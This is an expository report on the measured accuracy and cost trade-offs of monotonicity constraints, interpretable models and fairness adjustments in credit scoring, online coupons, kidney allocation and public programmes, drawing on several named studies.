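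With the smaller sample, the constraint can improve the model. Suppose the observed rates are 45% for borrowers with two missed payments and 35% for those with three. The constraint prevents the model from separating the groups, so it predicts 40% for both. That is correct for the first group and 5 points too low for the second. Without the constraint, the predictions would have been off by 5 and 10 points.

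If 45% and 35% were the true rates, perhaps because of a repayment plan, the common value of 40% would be wrong for both groups, and more data wouldn't help. The reversed constraints did the most damage on the two largest data sets. A large data set therefore keeps the harm from a constraint small only when the true relationship runs in the expected direction.

Koklev suggests that the performance loss depends on the number of constrained inputs relative to the amount of data. The Polish training set has 41 constrained inputs and 7,352 firms, of which only about 350 went bankrupt. The German training set has almost the same ratio, with four constrained inputs and 700 borrowers, but the constraints caused no clear loss there. The German results are too imprecise to refute Koklev's suggestion, but only the Polish results support the claim that small data sets with many constraints lose the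 most performance.

The small loss in predictive performance on large data sets is also less certain than it looks, because the two largest have only ten and eight inputs. The XGBoost model in the FinRegLab tests had 652. None of the five data sets has both hundreds of inputs and hundreds of thousands of borrowers, as a large lender's might.

Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, also tested XGBoost on Lending Club loans and appear to have found a larger loss of accuracy. Two of the researchers, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, put the difference in the second decimal place in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, which suggests a loss of around 0.01, compared with only about 0.001 in Koklev's Lending Club test. The studies may have used different inputs, constraints or measures of accuracy, but the loss evidently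 isn't always negligible, even with a million loans.

The constraints in that study moved predictions towards the average. Predicted risk fell more for people who later defaulted than for those who repaid, which would explain the lower accuracy. The constraints also raised the predicted risk of some borrowers whom the unconstrained model rated as low-risk, often younger people with higher incomes. Alonso-Robisco and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm access to credit.

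### Easier to justify, but no easier to read

A monotonicity constraint doesn't make a model smaller. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the best unconstrained XGBoost model had 2,000 trees, each up to three splits deep, while the best constrained model had 500 trees, each up to nine splits deep. A tree three splits deep has at most 8 endpoints and a tree nine splits deep has at most 512, so the constrained model could have as many as 256,000 endpoints and the unconstrained model 16,000. A lender that wants a model people can read in full has to restrict it much more.

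The guarantee also covers changes to only one input at a time, while a real event often changes several. When a Taiwanese customer misses a payment, the months of delay increase and the amount paid that month falls. Koklev constrained the months of delay but not the amounts paid. In principle, the model could raise the customer's predicted risk for the delay and lower it by more for the smaller payment.

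Constraining more inputs would close some of these gaps, but a developer needs to justify the direction chosen for each input. Koklev advises leaving out inputs such as age, whose relationship with default often changes direction. A plausible direction doesn't always justify a constraint, either. One of the Taiwanese constraints prevents the model from rating single customers as safer than otherwise identical married ones, and US law forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status.

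## Requiring a credit score simple enough to read in full

Some critics of machine learning want lenders to go beyond monotonicity constraints and use only models that a person can read in full. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) found that logistic regression had an AUC about 0.018 lower than XGBoost on US credit bureau data. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends partly on how well a lender or regulator can check a complex model by other means, and researchers disagree about that.

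### What a lender loses with logistic regression

In a study for FinRegLab, Zhao and Cochran used credit bureau files and bank account transactions for 424,546 people who opened a new credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. Just over 2% of these borrowers defaulted within a year, for example by falling 90 days behind or going bankrupt.

The team built its logistic regressions much as banks do. For credit bureau data, it divided borrowers into five segments and fitted a separate short formula to each, so people with a past bankruptcy, for example, had a different formula from people with clean records. XGBoost could use every eligible input, and its model for credit bureau data had 1,414 trees, each up to seven splits deep. The table gives AUCs for about 108,000 borrowers not used in training.

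| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Loss from using logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau records | 0.8653 | 0.8831 | 0.0178 |
| Credit bureau records and bank data | 0.8682 | 0.8854 | 0.0172 |
| Bank data only | 0.7822 | 0.7987 | 0.0165 |
| Commercial credit score and bank data | 0.8704 | 0.8723 | 0.0019 |

The loss on credit bureau records is 2% of XGBoost's AUC, or 4.6% of its advantage over guessing. In FinRegLab's earlier tests with Stanford, logistic regression trailed XGBoost by almost three times as much, but it used a single formula for everyone. Part of the difference may be that five formulas for different kinds of borrower can capture some of the combinations that a single formula misses. An older benchmark of 41 methods also found a larger gap, with gains of 0.03 to 0.05 for methods that combine many models, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring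 for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026).

Logistic regression performed almost as well as the trees when it could use a commercial credit score. Such a score already condenses much of a credit file into one number, which leaves less for the trees to add. But a model that relies on a commercial score is only as readable as that score, and outsiders usually can't see the formula.

Zhao and Cochran also simulated lenders that approve everyone whose predicted default risk is below a cut-off. They weighted the borrowers to resemble people opening credit accounts nationally. These are the results for credit bureau data.

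| Highest risk approved | Applicants approved, logistic regression | Applicants approved, XGBoost | Defaulters approved, logistic regression | Defaulters approved, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 65.2% | 67.7% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| 5% | 74.9% | 76.0% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| 7% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 31.8% | 27.2% |

A cautious lender that had to give up XGBoost would mainly lose customers. At the 3% cut-off, its approval rate would fall by 2.5 percentage points. A lender that accepts risks of up to 7% would approve about as many people as before, but would lend to nearly a third of those who go on to default, up from just over a quarter.

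The simple model, a logistic regression, didn't help minority applicants. It lowered AUC by 0.025 for Black and Hispanic borrowers and by 0.015 for white borrowers. At the 3% cut-off, it approved 56.7% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 69.0% of white applicants, compared with 60.2% and 71.5% under XGBoost. The adverse impact ratio was therefore 0.82 with logistic regression and 0.84 with XGBoost. At the 7% cut-off, it was 0.91 with both models.

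These figures probably overstate how much accuracy many banks would lose. The XGBoost models had no monotonicity constraints and no cap on the number of inputs, while banks often use far fewer inputs. A bank that would have limited its inputs anyway starts with a less accurate model, so it would lose less by switching to a simple score. The test borrowers opened their accounts in the same twelve months as the training borrowers, so the comparison can't show which kind of model would stay more accurate in a recession.

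### When a regulator should insist on a simple model

A lender may be willing to give up some accuracy to understand its own model. A regulator has a further reason to want a readable model, because the lender may have built it with different aims. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) analyse this conflict mathematically in *Unpacking the Black Box*. In their analysis, the lender wants the most accurate predictions. The regulator also wants something else, such as smaller gaps between racial groups, but can understand only a simple description of the lender's model, a linear regression that approximates the model's predictions from a few inputs.

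If the regulator bans complex models, it can read the whole model and dictate every weight. It can instead allow any model whose simple description has the weights it wants. The lender then adjusts the part of its model that the description covers and sets the rest as it prefers.

Suppose the regulator can follow only one input, late payments. Half of the borrowers who have paid late, and half of those who haven't, also have a home-equity credit line. The regulator is worried about a recession and believes that a credit line raises default risk by 6 percentage points. By the regulator's estimate, a model that ignores credit lines is 3 points too low for borrowers who have one and 3 points too high for the rest, which gives an average squared error of 9.

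A regulator that allows a complex model can control the average risk and the effect of late payments, but not how the model treats credit lines. If the lender thinks a credit line adds 2 points of risk, its model will be 2 points off from the regulator's point of view, for a squared error of 4, and the regulator should allow the complex model. But if the lender thinks a credit line lowers risk by 2 points, its model will be 4 points off, for a squared error of 16, and the regulator should insist on the simple one.

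In general, the regulator does better with a complex model and a simple description when

min E[(f − f* − x·β)²] < min E[(f* − x·β)²]

Here f is the lender's ideal model, f* is the regulator's, and x stands for the inputs in the description. The weights β are chosen separately on each side to make that side as small as possible. The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the description misses. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model misses. Full transparency is therefore best when the lender and regulator disagree a lot in ways the description can't capture, or when a simple model misses little of the regulator's ideal.

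If the regulator and the lender differ only in how much they care about certain kinds of borrower, no regulation is needed when the lender can use a flexible model trained on enough data. That model can predict well for every kind of borrower, so both sides will want the same one. With a simple model, better predictions for some borrowers mean worse predictions for others, so the two sides would disagree about its weights.

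For a regulator that dislikes gaps between groups, the analysis gives a specific ideal:

f* = f + k × (m − m̄)

In this formula, f is the predicted chance of repayment, m is the probability that an applicant with this credit file belongs to a minority, m̄ is the minority's share of all applicants, and k reflects how much the regulator dislikes the gap. If k is 0.5 and the minority share is 20%, the formula adds 5 percentage points to the predicted chance of repayment for an applicant with a 30% probability of belonging to the minority. The disagreement depends entirely on m, so the description should use the inputs that best predict group membership, whereas a general-purpose description would use the inputs that best predict repayment.

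### The test on credit card borrowers

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested both kinds of description on about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012, using 80% of them for training. About 15% defaulted within two years. The complex model was XGBoost with 518 inputs. Each description used five inputs, as did the simple alternative, a linear regression. Lenders in the test approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

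Both gaps in the table are the majority's figure minus the minority's, in percentage points. The last column shows how much each model reduces the Brier score from 0.130, the score from predicting the average repayment rate for everyone.

| Model | Gap in approvals | Gap in predicted repayment | Brier score | Improvement over predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no regulation | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 | 28% |
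| XGBoost, general description | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 | 21% |
| XGBoost, description aimed at disparities | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 | 21% |
| Five inputs, lender's weights | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 | 15% |
| Five inputs, regulator's weights | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 | 12% |

The description targeted at disparities nearly closed the approval gap, and the model still predicted better than either simple model. The general description mostly covered past delinquencies, such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been late. The targeted description added the average credit card limit and whether the person usually paid the card off in full, which are more informative about access to credit.

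The simple model narrowed the approval gap more than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction gives the reduction as only 1.0 point, but in the results table the gap fell from 4.5 points to 1.8, or to 1.0 with the regulator's weights. The model's main weakness was its predictions.

The finding that the gap closed also applies only at the 85% cut-off. The regulated XGBoost model still predicted repayment rates 4.0 points lower for minority borrowers, a slightly larger gap than under the regulator's five-input model. A lender that used another cut-off, or set interest rates from the predictions, could still treat the groups differently. The regulation also removed more than a quarter of XGBoost's improvement over predicting the average.

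In a second test, the regulator cared only about predictions in a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused would all repay in good times and all default in a recession. With a targeted description, XGBoost had a Brier score of 0.156 in the recession, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's five-input model. The researchers conclude that both sides are better off with the regulated complex model, which is true if the regulator would otherwise dictate the simple model's weights. But a recession counts for 20% of the lender's average score in this test, and that average is 0.131 with the regulated XGBoost model and 0.123 with a five-input model whose weights the lender chooses itself. A lender might therefore prefer a simple model that the regulator leaves alone.

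### Five inputs are too few for a fair comparison

A readable model can do better than the five-input model. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression with a commercial credit score as its only input. Its Brier score was 0.1031, far better than the five-input model's and equal to XGBoost's under the targeted description. The paper doesn't report an approval gap for the credit-score model, so it is unclear whether a regulator would prefer it to the five-input model.

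The simple model did worse mostly because it dropped inputs. A logistic regression with all 518 inputs had an AUC of 0.863, 0.005 below XGBoost. Nobody could easily follow 518 weights, but a lender can choose any number of inputs between 5 and 518. The researchers repeated the test with 10 and 20 inputs and reported the same pattern, though even 20 may be fewer than a bank would use across several formulas.

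The researchers also gave the regulator in the test unusual abilities. They set the weights in the description by training an XGBoost model to optimize for the regulator's aims, using data on borrowers' likely race. A regulator able to do this could also measure the approval gap directly, as lenders already do with the AIR, and require the lender to reduce it. Descriptions may be more useful for problems that are hard to measure in advance, such as how a model would perform in a recession.

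### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should not use complex models for high-stakes decisions when interpretable ones would do. She argued that interpretable models can match the accuracy of complex ones in many such settings, so the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often unnecessary. She also argued that post hoc explanations of complex models mislead. If an explanation reproduced every prediction of a complex model, the lender could use the explanation as its model. If it agrees with the model for only 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the lender may not know which applicants those are.

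*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compares complex models with an additive model, which reads a value for each input from that input's own curve and adds the values up. A person can print the curves and work out any prediction by hand. On public data sets about subjects such as spam, wine quality and heart disease, the average AUC was 0.917 for the complex models, 0.900 for the additive model and 0.883 for plain linear models.

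The difference of 0.017 is close to the 0.018 that Zhao and Cochran measured, but none of these data sets concerns credit. The 0.917 is also an average over four types of complex model. Choosing the best type for each data set would probably beat that average, which would make the additive model's loss larger.

In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) found a smaller loss, or none, on 24 real data sets, including some on credit risk. One of the models, an explainable boosting machine (EBM), is an additive model with extra tables for selected pairs of inputs. Another, RuleFit, takes short rules from decision trees and gives each a weight. Krishnamoorthy's own method, IAIML, looks for pairs of inputs that predict well together even if neither does so alone. The table shows the better of IAIML's two versions.

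| Model | Average AUC | Average number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 133 |
| IAIML | 0.900 | 140 |

The number of parts roughly measures how much a reviewer would have to inspect. The parts are the endpoints of the trees in LightGBM and XGBoost, and the entries in the tables behind the curves in an EBM.

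The EBM's result supports Rudin, since it matched XGBoost, but the EBM had more parts than XGBoost did. Those parts are easier to follow, because a reviewer can see how the EBM treats income on one chart, while XGBoost's treatment of income is spread across many trees. Even so, an EBM takes much more reading than a traditional scorecard. The two compact models had fewer than a tenth as many parts as XGBoost, and their AUC was about 0.008 lower, which is 2% of XGBoost's advantage over guessing.

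Simpler models can even perform better when data is scarce. On three medical data sets of 155 to 768 patients, the better version of IAIML beat all the other methods by 0.005 to 0.010. Krishnamoorthy attributes this partly to compact models being less sensitive to chance patterns. With so few patients, though, differences this small could be due to chance. The advantage would matter less to a large lender, which has far more data.

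*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) went further and built scores that a person can add up by hand. The scores performed nearly as well as XGBoost on many of 12 data sets, although the researchers used the same few settings for all the scores and did little tuning.

Rudin's first claim holds up fairly well. A good interpretable model usually loses less than 0.02 of AUC, and sometimes nothing. Even a loss this small can matter to a lender, as the change in approvals at the 3% cut-off shows. The size of the loss also depends on what counts as interpretable, because the model that matched XGBoost had thousands of parts.

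### What post hoc explanations leave out

Selbæk and Hammer also tested how much of a complex model an explanation conveys. They turned each explanation into a predictor by reading off each input's effect and adding the effects up, then checked how well it reproduced the complex model's output on new data. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than always guessing the model's average output.

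SHAP scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54. Rescaling the effects raised SHAP only to 0.82 but LIME to 0.76, so much of LIME's error was in the size of the effects. SHAP's remaining shortfall comes largely from combinations of inputs, which separate curves can't show.

This test doesn't show that SHAP gives refused applicants the wrong reasons. For a single applicant, SHAP's contributions always add up exactly to the difference between that applicant's prediction and the average. The researchers averaged these contributions over many people to get one curve per input, and those averaged curves miss a fifth of the variation. But methods for explaining individual predictions often disagree about which inputs drove them, so an applicant could receive different reasons depending on the lender's software.

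The predictor built from SHAP's curves had an AUC of 0.895, almost the same as the additive model's 0.900. A reviewer who reads only the curves of a complex model therefore learns about as much as one who reads an additive model, which consists entirely of its curves. But the complex model also uses combinations of inputs that its curves don't show, and most of its extra accuracy comes from those combinations.

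Blattner, Nelson and Spiess partly answer Rudin's second objection. An explanation can leave out most of a model and still be useful to a regulator if it covers the part where the regulator and the lender disagree. That doesn't help an applicant, who wants to know the reasons for one refusal and can't say in advance which part of the model to examine.

According to Zhao and Cochran, most lenders seem to limit a model's structure and then use post hoc tools on what remains. Models with thousands of inputs are more common among online lenders and other non-banks than among banks.

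A lender can also add a few combinations to a readable model. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* describes a method from 2022 that uses decision trees to find useful rules and adds them as terms in a logistic regression. One term might add to the score of anyone who has both late payments and a mortgage above $200,000. A reviewer can read such a term as easily as any other, but a lender that keeps adding rules will eventually have a model so long that nobody reads it in full.

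## Measured costs in online coupons, kidney allocation and public data sets

In a simulation for an online shop, giving men and women coupons equally often raised the cost of wrong predictions by 8.5%, although accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Readable rules for allocating donated kidneys in the US raised the cost of wrong decisions by 9.1%. But in tests for four public programmes, closing large fairness gaps had almost no measured cost. The cost depends heavily on which mistakes a constraint adds and on whether the organisation can change how many people it selects.

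### Coupons for shoppers about to leave

von Zahn, Feuerriegel and Kühl (2021) simulated a coupon scheme for Digitec Galaxus, the largest online retailer in Switzerland. Their model uses a visitor's clicks, such as how many pages they open and how long they stay on each, to predict whether they will leave without buying. Visitors whom the model expects to leave get a discount coupon. A coupon for someone who would have bought anyway wastes the discount, while a visitor who gets no coupon and leaves may be a lost sale. The researchers put a dollar cost on each error, separately for men and women, using typical profit margins in the industry.

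The data covered 400 visits during one week in the summer of 2019, about four fifths of them by men. The baseline was an XGBoost model whose cut-off minimised the cost of errors on the training data. To equalise coupon rates, the researchers used reject option classification, which switches a model's least certain decisions.

| | Baseline | Equal coupon rates |
|---|---|---|
| Women who get a coupon | 83.7% | 89.1% |
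| Men who get a coupon | 91.5% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy for women | 83.3% | 80.9% |
| Accuracy for men | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| Cost of errors per visit | $0.508 | $0.551 |

The researchers also tried to equalise error rates instead of coupon rates. Their measure of the gap in errors fell from 0.127 to 0.028, and the cost rose to $0.554 per visit, 9.1% above the baseline.

### Why a small loss of accuracy can cost more money

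Suppose a wasted coupon costs a shop $1 and a lost sale costs $4. For 1,000 visitors, the baseline model wastes 100 coupons and loses 100 sales, so it is right 80% of the time and its errors cost $500. A constrained model wastes 80 coupons and loses 130 sales. Its accuracy is one point lower, at 79%, but its errors cost $600, which is 20% more.

Accuracy reflects only the 10 additional errors, while the cost also reflects the 20 errors that changed from the cheap kind to the expensive kind. Lenders face the same problem with defaults.

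Something similar happened in the coupon study. Judging by the published rates, the constrained model withheld about 26 coupons per 1,000 visits by men that the baseline would have given. About 16 of them would have gone to men who left without buying, and 10 to men who bought anyway. Accuracy for men hardly changed as a result, but each of the 16 coupons wrongly withheld cost $4.24. Changes in men's errors account for 77% of the total increase in cost. Women got about 54 more coupons per 1,000 visits, but about 39 of those went to women who would have bought without one.

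The 8.5% is a share of the losses from wrong predictions, not of the shop's profit. At $0.043 a visit, the constraint would cost about $43,000 per million visits. This estimate is rough because each test used 80 visits, only about 16 of them by women. Von Zahn and colleagues repeated the test with 30 random splits, but they drew every split from the same 400 visits. They also used past visits, so they had to assume how often a coupon would save a sale.

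Women already got coupons about 92% as often as men, well above the usual minimum of 80%, so the shop had little need for the constraint by that standard.

### Readable rules for donated kidneys

Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the US go unused. The organisation that recovers a kidney has to offer it to compatible patients in a fixed order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates while it waits. The organisation can offer it out of sequence to someone further down the list, which may save the kidney but passes over patients with higher priority.

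Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built models to identify kidneys that should be offered out of sequence. The models predict whether any of the first 100 patients on the list will accept a kidney. The researchers set a penalty of 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence and 0.5 for needlessly taking an easy-to-place one out. As with a lender's break-even cut-off, a kidney should therefore stay in sequence if its chance of early acceptance is at least 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 2/3.

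The researchers used two sets of readable rules. One is a single decision tree, and the other is 80 rules taken from a random forest, a model that averages many trees grown on different random samples of the data. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for the acceptance rate of the kidneys it covers, and it gives an answer only if the whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. For example, a rule with an interval of 92% to 94% keeps the kidney in sequence, while one with 49% to 71% gives no answer.

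If the tree and the rule set agree, or only one of them gives an answer, the system uses that answer. Otherwise it refers the kidney to a reviewer. XGBoost served as the reviewer in the test, which covered 21,574 kidneys.

| Pathway | Share of kidneys | Average cost, XGBoost | Average cost, rules | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and rule set agree | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 | 4.8% |
| Only the tree answers | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 | 28.0% |
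| Only the rule set answers | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 | 20.0% |
| Referred to XGBoost | 6.5% | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0% |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.131 | 0.143 | 9.1% |

The rules settled 93.5% of cases. Where the tree and the rule set agreed, their accuracy was 84.9%, almost the same as XGBoost's 85.3%. But there are so many of these kidneys that they still account for about a third of the total increase in cost. The other two thirds come from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only the tree or only the rule set gave an answer.

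### Where the hard cases go

A system that answers only when it is confident handles the easy cases and refers the hard ones. XGBoost's average cost was also lower on the kidneys where the tree and the rule set agreed, and the remaining fifth accounted for a third of its total cost. Whoever takes over the hard cases will therefore make more mistakes per case, even if they are as capable as the system that referred them.

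Referral also affects how much the rules increase the measured cost. The increase is zero for referred kidneys because XGBoost decides them in both versions. If the system acted only when the tree and the rule set agreed, the overall increase would fall from 9.1% to 3.1%, but the share of kidneys needing review would rise from 6.5% to 20.6%.

The 3.1% was calculated as if human reviewers decided as well as XGBoost. On the additional kidneys that the stricter policy would refer, the rules had an average cost of 0.278 and XGBoost about 0.223. Referring these kidneys reduces the cost only if the reviewers' average is below 0.278. Neither figure includes the reviewers' time, during which the kidney keeps deteriorating.

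Cut-offs based only on the Kidney Donor Profile Index, a standard clinical measure of a donor kidney's quality, had an average cost of 0.180. Even the version of the rules with the 9.1% increase did much better, keeping about three quarters of XGBoost's improvement over those cut-offs.

The rules can also be checked against the medical literature, which would be hard to do with XGBoost. An AI agent compared 113 rules with the literature and suggested reversing eight. Six of those take kidneys with signs of acute injury out of sequence, although recent studies suggest that such kidneys can work well after transplant. This was only a trial of the method, and doctors would have to confirm the suggestions. But it shows a weakness in the cost figures. Pollack and colleagues measured errors against past acceptances, so a rule that departs from an outdated practice counts as wrong.

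### Separate cut-offs in eight evaluations

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) tested one fairness tool in eight evaluations, in areas including lending, criminal justice, health care and education. The tool, ThresholdOptimizer, sets separate cut-offs for each group without changing the trained model. One evaluation used the records of 18,692 US law students to predict who would pass the bar exam. The gap in the table is the difference between two racial groups in the share of students predicted to pass.

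| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.329 | 0.010 | 0.148 |
| Random forest | 0.336 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.342 | 0.014 | 0.159 |

The models reduced the gap by nearly the same amount, but gradient boosting lost 16 times as much accuracy as the random forest. Narla presents the random forest as a counterexample to the idea that large gains in fairness require large losses in accuracy.

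Narla also warns that these accuracy losses combine the effects of two changes. The baseline models use the software's standard cut-off. Among the cut-offs that give equal pass rates, ThresholdOptimizer picks those with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for people who pass and the accuracy for people who fail. Narla did not test a model that maximised balanced accuracy without the fairness constraint, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

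The change of goal alone could lower accuracy substantially. Suppose 900 of 1,000 students pass. A model that predicts a pass for everyone has an accuracy of 90% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. A model that correctly classifies 75% of the students who pass and 75% of those who fail scores 75% on both measures. Switching to the second model lowers accuracy by 15 points, even without a fairness constraint.

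The random forest's small loss of accuracy is also doubtful. A random forest can fit its training records almost perfectly, and ThresholdOptimizer chose the cut-offs on those same records. Many cut-offs then look equally good, and the chosen ones may work badly for new people. On two other data sets, the random forest's gap widened under the constraint but narrowed when Narla chose the cut-offs on separate records, a check that did not include the law students. A random forest that predicted a pass for nearly everyone would also show a small gap and a small loss of accuracy, but it would be of little use.

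On data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, gradient boosting without a fairness constraint predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. With the constraint, the rates were almost equal, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%. The actual default rate was 20%. A lender that followed the constrained model would have turned away far more poor borrowers than before.

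Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that many earlier studies compared fairness methods that started from different unconstrained models or enforced the fairness constraint to different degrees. After correcting for both problems in thousands of model evaluations, they found that adjusting the cut-offs of the most accurate model did at least as well as every other method they could test.

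Separate cut-offs can also make a small gap worse. In Narla's evaluations, they widened the gap for three of the four models that started below 0.05. They narrowed it for nine of the 14 that started above 0.2. Excluding groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, one of which had a single member, raises that count to 13.

### Four public programmes with almost no loss

Some of the most optimistic evidence on fairness costs is several years old. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or projects:

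- mental health outreach to people recently released from jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- advice for US teachers whose classroom fundraising might fail

The researchers measured fairness by recall, the share of people in need whom the programme would reach. Without a fairness constraint, recall in the Kansas programme was about 50% higher for white people than for everyone else, and the gap among students in El Salvador was several times larger. They then set separate cut-offs for each group to equalise recall, keeping the total number selected the same. They chose the cut-offs on past data and tested them on data from a later period.

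The gaps mostly closed. Precision, the share of people selected who were in need, changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme.

Precision is a good measure of success only if a programme does the most good for the people at highest risk. A field trial of the Kansas model supports that assumption. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, found that outreach worked best for the highest-risk group, more than half of whom returned to jail within a year.

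### How a fixed number of places changes the cost

A lender or a shop can respond to a fairness constraint by approving more loans or sending more coupons. A programme with 500 places can't. If it has k places, P people are in need and T of them get a place, then k − T places go to people who don't need them and P − T people in need miss out. With a cost of a for each wasted place and b for each person missed, the total cost is

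a(k − T) + b(P − T) = ak + bP − (a + b)T

Only T can change, so the model that reaches the most people in need always has the lowest total cost, whatever a and b are. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove this in general in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*. A constraint therefore can't replace low-cost errors with high-cost ones, as it did with the coupons, unless the cost of an error differs between groups.

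The remaining loss comes from giving places to people who are less likely to need them, and it can be small. Suppose the last 50 white people selected for outreach each have a 45% chance of returning to jail, and the next 50 non-white people in line each have a 40% chance. Swapping the two groups means reaching, on average, 2.5 fewer people who would return to jail. With 500 places, precision falls by half a percentage point.

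Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani suggest that having few places helps to keep the loss of accuracy small. The cut-off then falls among people at high risk, so a small change in each group's cut-off is enough to equalise recall. They expect larger losses in programmes with many places, or where the data predict need much better for one group than for another. They did not test this explanation directly.

Scarcity can also widen the original gap. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) shows that when one group has a higher average risk, the ratio between the groups' selection rates grows as places become scarcer and the ranking becomes more accurate. Suppose risk follows a bell curve in two groups of equal size, with an average half a standard deviation higher in one. A perfectly accurate ranking selects members of the higher-risk group 1.5 times as often as members of the other group when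 half of all people are selected, and 3.9 times as often when only 1% are. If the ranking's correlation with true risk is 0.5, the ratios are 1.2 and 2.0. Equalising selection rates would therefore mean moving a larger share of the places. Equalising recall may not, because it lets a group with more people in need receive more places.

A poor method can make fairness seem to require a much larger loss of performance than it does. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) compares ways to select 25% of the people in three public data sets. A method that equalised error rates reached between 24% and 26% of those in need, about the same as a lottery. On the diabetes data, the paper's own method reached 44% and left a gap in recall of less than one percentage point. Equal error rates are a stricter requirement than equal recall, but the comparison suggests much of the loss came from the method. On the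 other two data sets, the paper's method left recall gaps of 25 and 32 percentage points.

Equalising recall can greatly reduce the number of people in need a programme reaches when its model has much better information about one group. Suppose a programme has 100 places for two groups of 1,000 people, and 100 people in each group are in need. In group A, the model can identify 100 people who each have an 80% chance of being in need. It has no useful information about group B, so everyone there has a 10% chance. If all the places go to group A, the programme reaches 80 people in need. To equalise recall, it has to give about 89 places to group B and 11 to group A, and reaches only about 18 people in need.

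Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this loss has no upper limit in general, and propose a weaker rule that limits it. The rule compares the number of people reached in each group with the number the programme could reach if that group got every place. In the example, those maximums are 80 for group A and 10 for group B. Giving each group 50 places reaches 40 people in group A and 5 in group B, half the maximum for each. The programme then reaches 45 people in need. With two groups, the rule never reduces the total by more than half.

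## The computing cost of fairer and more interpretable models

Making a model fairer or more interpretable can also take extra computing. For the kinds of model that lenders use, this usually costs little. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) trained about four million small models for roughly $165. Making language models interpretable can take far more computing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) estimate that their interpretable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability.

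### When to stop retraining

A lender can look for an equally accurate but fairer model by retraining, because chance, such as which past borrowers are in the training data, makes each model slightly different. But another attempt might always find an even fairer one, and Richard Pace, the consultant who disputes the value of such searches, has complained that nobody has set a limit on them.

Hays and colleagues propose that a lender stop when

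b × (expected fall in the gap from one more model) ≤ c

Here c is the cost of training one more model, and b is the value of reducing the gap by one unit. The law doesn't set b, so the lender has to choose it and may have to defend that choice.

Suppose the gaps of retrained models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the lender values each point at $10,000.

| Models trained so far | Expected fall in the gap from one more | Value of that fall |
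|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | $11,300 |
| 10 | 0.1 points | $950 |
| 60 | 0.013 points | $130 |
| 100 | 0.007 points | $70 |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 points | $6 |

If each model costs $1,000 to train, the lender should stop after about 10 models, having spent $10,000. At $100 each, it should stop after about 75 and spend $7,500. At $1 each, it should train about 5,000 and spend $5,000. Cheaper training mostly lengthens the search, because the gain from the next model is roughly inversely proportional to the number already trained. These stopping points are averages, and a lender that finds a very small gap early should stop sooner.

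A regulator can also use the rule to estimate how much a lender values narrowing the gap. If a lender in this example stops after 10 models that cost $1 each, it apparently values narrowing the gap by a percentage point at no more than about $10.

### Proving that more searching isn't worthwhile

A real lender doesn't know in advance how much the gap will vary between models. Hays and colleagues therefore split the expected fall into two parts: the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, and the average improvement if it does. The improvement can't be larger than the best gap so far, since that would take the gap below zero. For the chance, they prove an upper limit after t models (for t of 2 or more):

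1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

With probability at least 1 − δ, this limit holds at every point in the search, so the lender can check it after each model and stop at any time.

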